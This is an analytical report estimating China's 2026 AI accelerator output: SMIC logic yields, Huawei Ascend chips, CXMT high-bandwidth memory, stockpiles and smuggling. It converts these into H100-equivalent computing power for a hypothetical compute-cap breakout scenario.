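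By the same calculation, Huawei triples the number of accelerators per wafer by splitting each 800 mm² die in half, as long as the manufacturer tests the dies before packaging them. A wafer holds about 65 of the larger dies, and only eight would work at the same defect density. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses combining smaller dies, advanced packaging and doubled wafer output as a way for China to compensate for its older processes.

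Under the same model, a 30% yield on the 910B's roughly 665 mm² die corresponds to a 48% yield on a 400 mm² die.

| Estimate | Yield as stated | Yield on a 400 mm² die | Accelerators' worth of logic a month from 20,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, N+3 | 20%, size not given | 20%, if it refers to a die of about this size | 290,000 |
| Epoch AI, illustration | 70% on 137 mm² | 35% | 500,000 |
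| Morgan Stanley for 2025, from Zafar | 30% on 665 mm² | 48% | 690,000 |
| Reuters in 2024, from Trivium China | 50% on 665 mm² | 66% | 940,000 |
| Morgan Stanley for 2027, from Zafar | 70% on 665 mm² | 81% | 1,150,000 |

The results differ by a factor of four. The Reuters and Morgan Stanley rows are probably too high for the Ascend 950, because they apply N+2 yields to the more difficult N+3 process. If TrendForce's 20% is right, it must refer to large dies. If only 20% of phone dies worked, the yield on an Ascend 950 die would be about 1%, too low for the mass production Huawei began in early 2026.

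Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more of the large dies than the model assumes. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering gives a yield of 41% instead of 35%. Huawei could also use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts. On the other hand, the model ignores dies that are too slow, wafers that the fab scraps, the space lost between dies, and the separate input and output dies that the Ascend 950 appears to contain. It also depends on a phone-chip yield that Epoch AI assumed and nobody outside SMIC has confirmed.

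Its boldest assumption is that all 20,000 wafers go to the Ascend 950. That would be China's entire output of advanced wafers by Nikkei's count, or a third of SemiAnalysis' figure for 2026. Even a quarter of those wafers, at a 35% yield, would supply logic for 125,000 accelerators a month, or 1.5 million a year, and memory would probably run out before logic did.

SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion but overstated one figure, writing that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers can hold only 1.6 million dies the size of the 910's, including defective ones. Millions of dies a year would be plausible.

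### Competition for the same lines

Ascend dies have always shared SMIC's 7nm lines with other chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen chip designers were seeking this capacity in July 2026, including Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu. Nikkei's sources say that central and local governments help allocate it, with Huawei given first priority and Cambricon second.

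JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 300,000–350,000 large dies in 2026, up from at most 30,000 in 2025, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. It expected Huawei to get 800,000–850,000 dies from Chinese fabs in 2026, up from 600,000–650,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, roughly four times JP Morgan's 2025 figure for Huawei.

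Both forecasts are compatible with the low estimate of capacity. At a yield of 30%, a wafer gives about 24 good dies of the 910's size. JP Morgan's forecast for 2025 would require about 2,200 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis' about 8,700. Morgan Stanley's ceiling for all of SMIC's AI chips in 2027 is 18,000 wafers a month. If any of these figures is roughly right, a large part of SMIC's advanced capacity makes something other than Ascends, and the government could reassign that capacity in a breakout.

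How much that would add depends on who loses the wafers. Moving them from Cambricon to Huawei would not necessarily add computing power, since Cambricon's chips would count towards the reserve too. Taking them from phones would add AI logic. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and at Epoch AI's assumed yield of about 320 phone processors per wafer, every ten million processors a year take up roughly 2,600 wafers a month. On N+3, those wafers could instead supply logic for 65,000 Ascend 950s a month.

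Giving up those phones would hurt Huawei, but China could still get phones from other Chinese makers. SemiAnalysis notes that Oppo and Xiaomi still have their processors made at TSMC. They might lose access to TSMC in the crisis that followed a collapse, and switching to AI chips would then hurt China far more.

Unused capacity is unlikely to be a large part of the reserve. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter it shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster than that of other customers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Both reports cover all of SMIC's processes, but fifteen designers are competing for the 7nm lines, so those lines are probably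 at least as full as the others.

### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend dies, and that packaging and module assembly take another two. TSMC processes a 7nm-class wafer in about half the time, 90 to 100 days, and packaging adds 30 to 60 days, for a total of four to five months.

Multi-patterning can't fully explain why SMIC's chips take six months to make, since TSMC also made its first 7nm chips without EUV and took less time. 3DTested suggests that SMIC has too few of the better lithography machines, so wafers wait for them, or that its fabs are less automated. If waiting is the main cause, SMIC could speed up urgent wafers by moving them to the front of the line, though this would delay the rest.

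JP Morgan's estimate of eight months is longer than the five months Epoch AI allows between a memory wafer and a finished accelerator. If JP Morgan is right, τ in the output formula should be eight months for chips that need new logic wafers. A production line that switched from phone chips to Ascends in January would then deliver its first accelerators in September rather than June.

The half-finished wafers already in the fab can't make up the difference. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes six months to finish each one has about 120,000 in progress at any time. The first patterning steps fix the layout of the transistors, so a wafer started for phone processors can't be switched to Ascends. For about six months after a collapse, the supply of new Ascend dies would depend almost entirely on what SMIC had started beforehand. Those wafers could include plenty of Ascends under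 a use cap, but would include none under a production cap that let the same lines make only phone chips. In that case, China would have to rely on any dies it had in storage.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei built up a stockpile of dies made abroad. TSMC could not legally make Ascend dies for Huawei, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs.

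Huawei has probably used most of these dies. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of it in 2026. As a check, SemiAnalysis' figures put sales at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and forecast 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips would require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

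Adding JP Morgan's estimate of about 600,000 Chinese-made dies to the 2.9 million from TSMC gives a supply of 3.5 million, which would leave about a million unused at the start of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 430,000 910Cs during the year. With the same packaging losses, those chips would use up roughly all of the remaining dies.

SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's output is higher, at 2.5 million dies in 2025. At that level, Huawei would have started 2026 with nearly 3 million unused dies and would still have close to 2 million at the end of the year. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast that the TSMC stock would soon run out.

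China's stock of older Ascend dies in December 2026 could therefore range from almost nothing to about 2 million. Two million dies would be enough for about 750,000 working 910Cs after packaging losses. Because these dies would not need the six months in the fab, they would be the fastest source of new accelerators after the finished chips, provided Huawei had memory to go with them.

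## High-bandwidth memory: CXMT, stockpiles and substitutes

Huawei can turn leftover Ascend dies into accelerators only if it has memory to package with them. Until 2026 most of that memory came from South Korea, and China is just beginning to produce its own HBM. The number of good memory stacks, M in the output formula, is therefore probably the smallest term for any Ascend that uses HBM.

### Building a stack

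The vertical connections in an HBM stack are copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias, which carry both data and power. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the steps that a memory maker adds to its ordinary DRAM process:

1. Etching machines cut narrow holes into the wafer, and other machines fill them with metal.
2. The fab glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds it from the usual 775 micrometres down to about 50, which exposes the far ends of the vias.
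3. It puts tiny solder bumps on both faces of the wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the accelerator.

The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres, and sometimes to within one. SK Hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once, while Samsung and Micron press and heat the layers one at a time, which takes longer.

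Vias also take up space on the die. A square millimetre of SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM. HBM therefore needs a larger die to hold the same amount of data, and larger dies fail more often. Patel and colleagues consider the via-making machines the main obstacle to converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM.

Stacking then multiplies the losses. If each bond succeeds with probability p, a stack of n dies on a base die works with probability

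stack yield = pⁿ

If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-high stacks and 89% of 12-high stacks work. At 95%, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Actual yields are lower than these calculated figures, because tilts that are harmless in a single layer can add up to a serious tilt over twelve.

If only 35% of dies worked and a factory stacked them without testing first, about one 8-high stack in 4,400 would have eight working dies.

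That 35% comes from Wang, Xie and Patel's 2026 SemiAnalysis study, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of its 8-high stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. A 70% stack yield implies that each bond succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and the overall yield would drop to about 20%.

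### Where CXMT stands in December 2026

Reports on CXMT's progress have conflicted all year. In January, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relayed a Korean report that the company would mass-produce HBM3 during 2026 and had already sent samples to Huawei and others. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later cited a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT had postponed HBM3 from the first half of the year to the second and had placed no orders for mass production. One industry source quoted there doubted that mass production would start in 2026 at all.

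In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply even 8-high HBM3 steadily. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 for the next version, HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to a summary in The Investor, a South Korean business publication, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leading manufacturers.

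The latest detailed account, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026), cites two people who said 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and it was likely to cost more than foreign equivalents.

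These reports are consistent if the "small quantities" of August were samples. In early December 2026, CXMT is probably at or near the start of limited HBM3E production, with substantial volume due in 2027. CXMT decided to go ahead despite discarding at least 70% of its output, which shows how badly Chinese chip designers need the memory.

Huawei may be getting different memory from the kind T-Head and Cambricon are testing. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard to run faster. Huawei has a reason to want the extra speed, because its Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second from four stacks. That is one terabyte a second from each, slightly more than the 960 gigabytes a second that the packaging company JCET advertises for its HBM3E design. Reports about standard HBM3 and HBM3E could therefore miss part of CXMT's output for Huawei.

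### Wafer capacity at CXMT and elsewhere

Wang and colleagues estimate how many of CXMT's wafer starts per month go to HBM, using the documents the company filed before its stock market listing:

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The figures from 2026 onwards are forecasts made before the reports of HBM3E production. The share of CXMT's wafers used for HBM depends on politics as well as technology. If the government had pushed CXMT to reach 20% by the end of 2026 rather than 2028, HBM would take up 70,000 wafers a month instead of 30,000.

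CXMT has good commercial reasons to hold back on HBM. During the current global memory shortage, ordinary DRAM earns a higher margin than CXMT's HBM and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and the company's listing prospectus contains no HBM project. But state funds own well over 30% of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues already assume that the government will steer it towards HBM.

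In a breakout, the government could ignore profit. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. But CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines, so in the first months its HBM output would depend more on how many via-making machines it owns than on its total capacity.

The second Chinese supplier, XMC, is harder to assess because sources differ on what it does. Patel and colleagues describe it as a Huawei affiliate that makes HBM wafers, which SJ Semiconductor then packages, and say its output was at research scale in August 2025. Tom's Hardware describes a project to bond and package HBM, with equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. That project would have to get its DRAM dies from a company such as CXMT. If Tom's Hardware is right, XMC's stacks would use some of CXMT's dies,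 and adding the two companies' output would count those dies twice. The error would be small for now if, as Epoch AI assumes, XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

Two other memory makers, JHICC and Swaysure, could have significant HBM capacity by 2030, according to Epoch AI. They are unlikely to matter in a breakout before then.

### From memory wafers to accelerators

The 950DT comes with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI expects the chips made in 2026 to have 96, in four 8-high stacks of 24 gigabytes, because CXMT is more likely to manage 8-high stacks than 12-high ones. Each DRAM die then holds 3 gigabytes, or 24 gigabits. The table below combines that design with SK Hynix's HBM3 density and the yields that Wang and colleagues assume.

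| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 24 gigabits ÷ 0.16 per mm² | 150 mm² |
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | area, corrected for the edge | about 417 |
| Working dies | 417 × 35% | 146 |
| Stacks assembled | 146 ÷ 8 | 18.2 |
| Working stacks | 18.2 × 70% | 12.8 |
| Memory for 950DTs | 12.8 ÷ 4 | 3.2 accelerators |

At the yields discussed earlier, a logic wafer provides dies for about 25 accelerators, so it needs roughly eight memory wafers. If CXMT made 30,000 HBM wafers a month, it could supply enough memory for about 77,000 working 950DTs after packaging losses of 20%, and their dies would take fewer than 4,000 logic wafers.

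CXMT's HBM output for 2026 is much lower than 30,000 wafers a month suggests, because Epoch AI treats that as the rate reached at the end of the year, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also assumes a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it, so accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity grew linearly from zero at the end of 2024 to 5,000 a year later, and then linearly to 30,000, CXMT would start about 106,000 HBM wafers in those twelve months.

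The wafers would yield 1.35 million stacks, at 12.8 stacks each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, or about 1.15 million stacks. At four stacks per package, that is enough for 287,000 packages, of which about 230,000 would work. Epoch AI's median is 240,000. The agreement is partly luck, since changing any of the yields would move the result by tens of thousands of chips.

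Later reports make the estimate of 240,000 look optimistic. It depends on wafers that CXMT started by July, when Wang and colleagues had just described its HBM3 supply as unstable. If those wafers were mostly for testing, the number of 950DTs with Chinese memory could be far smaller. If the estimate does hold up, the most likely reason is a separate, more successful line of custom memory for Huawei.

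Estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 run from about 2 million stacks to several million, but much of that spread comes from how analysts count. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older 910C, which uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks. Those stacks would hold about 32 million gigabytes in total, roughly the same as the 1.35 million larger stacks calculated above. The high estimates take a rate that CXMT might reach in December and apply it to the whole year. At 30,000 wafers a month, that gives 4.6 million of the larger stacks, or about 7 million of the smaller ones.

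Better yields could increase output faster than new machines could. If CXMT matched the 70% yield that Reuters reports for SK Hynix, the same wafers would supply almost three times as many accelerators.

Newer Ascends will need more memory. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Huawei executive Eric Xu said the 960 would have twice the computing power and memory of the 950 (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Doubling the 144-gigabyte version gives 288 gigabytes, three times the 96 gigabytes in the smaller 950DT. A fixed supply of HBM would then be enough for only a third as many 960DTs as smaller 950DTs. Each would be twice as fast, so total computing power would be a third lower. If memory were the bottleneck in a breakout, Huawei would do better to keep making the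 smaller 950DT.

### The foreign stock

Chinese companies bought most of their foreign HBM shortly before they lost access to it. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million stacks in total, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung had won little business from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell. It shipped about 7 million stacks to China in the four weeks between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls.

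Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight per chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had used them to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of packages failed. That would leave 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs at the same failure rate.

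Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stock in 2025. Making the resulting total of 430,000 910Cs would use up the rest of the stock in 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. No outsider has counted the remaining memory, so there could be a hidden store, but rising chip prices suggest that memory is scarce. Reuters found that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% by September 2026, as memory costs hampered production.

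If the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is nearly gone, the older Ascend dies that Huawei may still hold are much less useful. Two million of them would make a million 910C packages, which would need 8 million stacks of memory. China would have to make that memory itself, and CXMT could not use the same wafers to make memory for the 950DT.

### Smuggling

Export rules banned shipments of HBM stacks to China but allowed some less powerful chips that contained HBM. Patel and colleagues describe a network that used this gap, in which the Taiwanese company Faraday and the Samsung distributor CoAsia Electronics helped supply packages containing HBM, and buyers in China unsoldered the memory for use in other chips. SemiAnalysis reported that some of the chips in these packages didn't function. It thought the trade had stopped by September 2025, because both companies' revenues had returned to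 normal after it drew attention to them.

Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices and partner firms in third countries. Some intermediaries reportedly ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished AI chips, and Chinese companies recover the memory from them. In October, Reuters' sources also described unofficial channels where the memory sold for several times the normal price.

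Nobody has a reliable figure for the volume of smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates it by treating unusual jumps in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday as smuggling and dividing the excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The result, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, is enough memory for about 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Revenue can rise for reasons other than smuggling, and the method can't detect smuggling through other companies. Allowing for packaging losses, 80,000 chips would require only about $144 million of memory at that price, so a flow two or three times as large could easily go undetected.

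After a collapse, further deliveries would depend on foreign sellers and on governments that would probably be watching them more closely.

### The Ascend 950PR and slower memory

Huawei has been mass-producing the Ascend 950PR since early 2026, before CXMT had any significant output of HBM. Xu called the chip's memory HiBL 1.0 and described it as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM in the usual sense, because the memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The layout suggests something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume, though it may have designed a special version for Huawei.

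The main advantage of this memory is ample supply. Huawei reportedly planned to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, each with 128 gigabytes. Allowing for packaging losses of 20%, Huawei would need 120 million gigabytes. At the yields used above, CXMT gets about 307 gigabytes from an HBM wafer and at least three times that from an ordinary DRAM wafer. The 950PRs would therefore require at most about 11,000 ordinary wafers a month, or 3% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026. Logic dies or packaging would limit production of this chip long before memory did.

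Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later Ascend chips will use cheaper memory, though it thinks a severe shortage could change that. But Reuters' September report lists a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If "PR" again means cheaper memory, Huawei already plans to use it in its next generation of chips.

The drawback is the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older 910C and 40% of the 950DT's. Low bandwidth matters less the more often a chip can reuse each piece of data after reading it. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and each eight-bit weight takes up one byte. The 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs to process about 310 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 125 for the 950DT.

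Reading a long prompt easily meets that condition, because the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. So does *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large quantities of existing text. But the chip writes each answer one token at a time, so it would have to serve 310 conversations at once to stay busy. Each conversation also has its own stored history, which the chip must reread for every token and can't share with the others. Huawei therefore recommends the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers. Using both reserves scarce HBM for the work that benefits most from it.

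Memory bandwidth alone shouldn't stop a Chinese developer from pretraining frontier models on the 950PR, a chip without HBM. Developers have trained many leading models on H100s, and on paper the 950PR has slightly more bandwidth relative to its computing power. Patel and colleagues give the H100's memory bandwidth as 3 terabytes a second, which works out at about 670 operations per byte, compared with 625 for the 950PR. Two 950PRs match one H100 in eight-bit arithmetic, have a little more bandwidth, and hold over three times as much memory.

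Huawei itself assigns training to the 950DT because training needs high bandwidth both to memory and between chips. The 950PR has the same links to other chips as the 950DT, so its disadvantage is limited to memory. That would slow the parts of training that reuse data least, such as updating the weights after each step. A developer would also have to coordinate twice as many chips as with H100s, using software that has already failed DeepSeek. The case for pretraining on the 950PR rests on specifications and arithmetic, and a completed frontier run would be much better evidence.

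Besides pretraining their models, developers now improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computing power goes into writing those answers, and SemiAnalysis concluded from this that LPDDR and similar memory were unsuitable for leading models. That seems too strong for the 950PR, since developers also used H100s to generate text, which have a similar ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. But the 950PR would write each answer more slowly than a 950DT, and reinforcement learning on hard problems can require very long answers.

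A shortage of HBM therefore limits how well China could run and refine its models more than how much arithmetic it could perform. The shortage would do little to stop China from breaking a strict cap on training runs, because the roughly 800 Ascend 950s that could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a month could all be 950PRs.

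## Ascend output and what it amounts to in computing power

Huawei's output in 2026 consists mainly of three accelerators, the 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents.

### The chips and the roadmap

The table gives each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, for eight-bit numbers unless stated otherwise. The figures for the 960DT and 970 are Huawei's plans.

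| Chip | Logic dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2 × 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 780 (sixteen-bit) | 0.79 | 2025 |
| 950PR | 2 × 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 | 0.5 | early 2026 |
| 950DT | 2 × 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1,000 | 0.5 | late 2026 |
| 960DT | not announced | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2,000 | 1 | early 2027 |
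| 970 | not announced | not announced | 14.4 TB/s | 4,000 | 2 | late 2028 |

By this measure Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is weaker than the older 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make good AI chips, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910Cs. A simpler explanation is that the 950 has 40% less logic silicon. It is slightly faster than the 910C per square millimetre. It also handles eight-bit floating-point numbers directly, which the 910C can't do, so it runs models that use that format about 28% faster despite its lower rating.

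In 2025 Xu announced Huawei's next-generation chip, the Ascend 960, for the fourth quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company split it into the 960DT and the 960PR and moved the 960DT, the training version, up by three quarters. The memory figures for the 960DT come from the Russian trade site ServerNews (*ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). Huawei also admitted at its September event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, Peddie notes, so an earlier launch does not necessarily mean more computing power.

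The planned doubling of speed with each generation can also make growth in total computing power look larger than it is. SMIC's move from N+3 to N+4 would raise density by only about 20%, so making the 970 four times as fast as the 950 would take roughly 3.3 times as much logic silicon per package, unless Huawei improves the design or runs the chips faster. Bigger packages make each chip more powerful, but the same number of logic wafers would supply only slightly more computing power in total.

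Huawei plans to escape this limit with *LogicFolding*, which stacks logic dies. The company is trying the technique on phone processors first, and the first Ascend to use it, the 990, is due in 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack than small ones. Epoch AI calculates that if 12% of 800 mm² dies work, only about 1% of untested pairs will have two working dies.

### The first 950DTs

The 950DT has shipped in time for its planned release in the fourth quarter of 2026. A cluster of 950DTs in the southern port of Shantou began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. It serves foreign customers, who send their data to China for processing. Huawei and the state company China Telecom had launched a cluster in Shanghai in September that can hold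 up to 1,024 of the chips. Huawei's cloud division scheduled the launch of a commercial service on Ascend 950 clusters for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

These installations are small. The Shantou cluster cost about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 950DTs, with nothing left for the building or network.

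DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) that shortages of memory and other parts limit 950DT production this year to several hundred thousand chips, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill.

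That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs in 2026, but no public count of shipments confirms either figure. The known clusters also provide little evidence about Chinese memory, because they contain at most about 8,500 chips and smuggled HBM could have supplied all of them.

### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI divides Huawei's supply of each type of HBM by the amount the matching chip needs. For the 950PR, it uses Huawei's reported shipping plan.

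By eight-bit speed, a 950 counts as 0.505 H100-equivalents. Since the 910C has no eight-bit floating-point mode, Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at sixteen bits, where the H100 performs 989 trillion. Xu gave the speed of a system of 384 910Cs as 300,000 trillion operations a second, or about 781 trillion per chip, which gives a rating of 0.79. Multiplying the units by these ratings reproduces the total:

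| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Rating | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | leftover foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.790 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This supports the total but not the mix, which matters because a 910C has more than one and a half times the computing power of a 950.

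The least certain figure in the table is the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, because CXMT was still struggling to make that memory in the summer. But if Huawei finished none of them, the total would fall by only 14%, to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The choice of measure matters slightly more. If all the work used eight-bit floating-point numbers, a 910C would be worth about 0.4 H100s instead of 0.79, and the total would fall to about 710,000.

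Huawei's output looks better when measured by memory bandwidth, which may be the more useful figure for running finished models. The 1.5 million chips could together read about 3.9 million terabytes a second, as much as 1.3 million H100s at 3 terabytes a second each.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If 610,000 of those were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, which are half as fast, they amount to about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's unit output therefore nearly doubles in 2026, but the computing power it produces grows by less than 60%, because most of the new chips are 950s, which are rated below the 910C.

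About 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents depend on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that is running out. The other 500,000, mostly from the 950PR, use memory that Chinese companies could supply. For a breakout reserve, the 500,000 figure is the better guide to what Huawei could keep producing each year without foreign suppliers.

### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of 2025 Ascend output range from 200,000 to just over 800,000 accelerators. The table below converts each unit count to H100-equivalents using the same ratings, treating chips as 910Cs where the estimate does not name a model.

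| Estimate | Year | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2025 | 800,000 | 630,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | 580,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 650,000 |
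| Epoch AI, all sources | 2026 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2026 | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 |

McGuire's median case for 2025 came from the top of a range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans. The aggressive case was double that and was meant to exceed what most analysts thought possible. SemiAnalysis published a forecast close to the aggressive case in September 2025, and Epoch AI later arrived at almost the same number as its central estimate, so McGuire's median case now looks too low.

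Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether analysts counted chips made with foreign parts. JP Morgan forecast 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies for 2025. With two dies per 910C and a fifth of packages failing, those would make about 250,000 accelerators, close to the Commerce Department's figure. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also counted chips made with Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and Korean memory. American officials may have been right about what China could make alone, even if Huawei finished far more chips that year.

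A second source of confusion is the difference between dies and finished accelerators. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as expecting up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. That range is far below SemiAnalysis' own forecast of 805,000 but close to the 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thought CXMT's memory could support in 2026, so it may leave out the stockpile of foreign memory.

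The estimates for 2026 are closer together, but they assume different mixes of chips. McGuire divides production equally between 910Cs and 950s, while Epoch AI expects more than two 950s for every 910C. The average chip is therefore worth 0.65 H100-equivalents in McGuire's estimate and 0.59 in Epoch AI's. For 2027, McGuire assumes only 950s, with 2 million in the median case (about 1 million H100-equivalents) and 4 million in the aggressive case (about 2 million). McGuire wrote before Huawei brought the 960 forward, but memory could prevent that faster chip from adding much to the total.

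The firmest public evidence covers only a small part of Huawei's output. In September 2025 Xu said that the company had installed more than 300 systems, each holding up to 384 of its 910C chips. If all were full, they contained at least 115,000 chips, about a fifth of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of that year. Huawei also sells Ascends in smaller servers, so the two numbers are compatible, but the estimate could still be far off.

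### Other Chinese designers

A national estimate has to include Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and the smaller designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces. If that share holds in 2026, the other designers would add 220,000 H100-equivalents and bring the national total to about 1.1 million.

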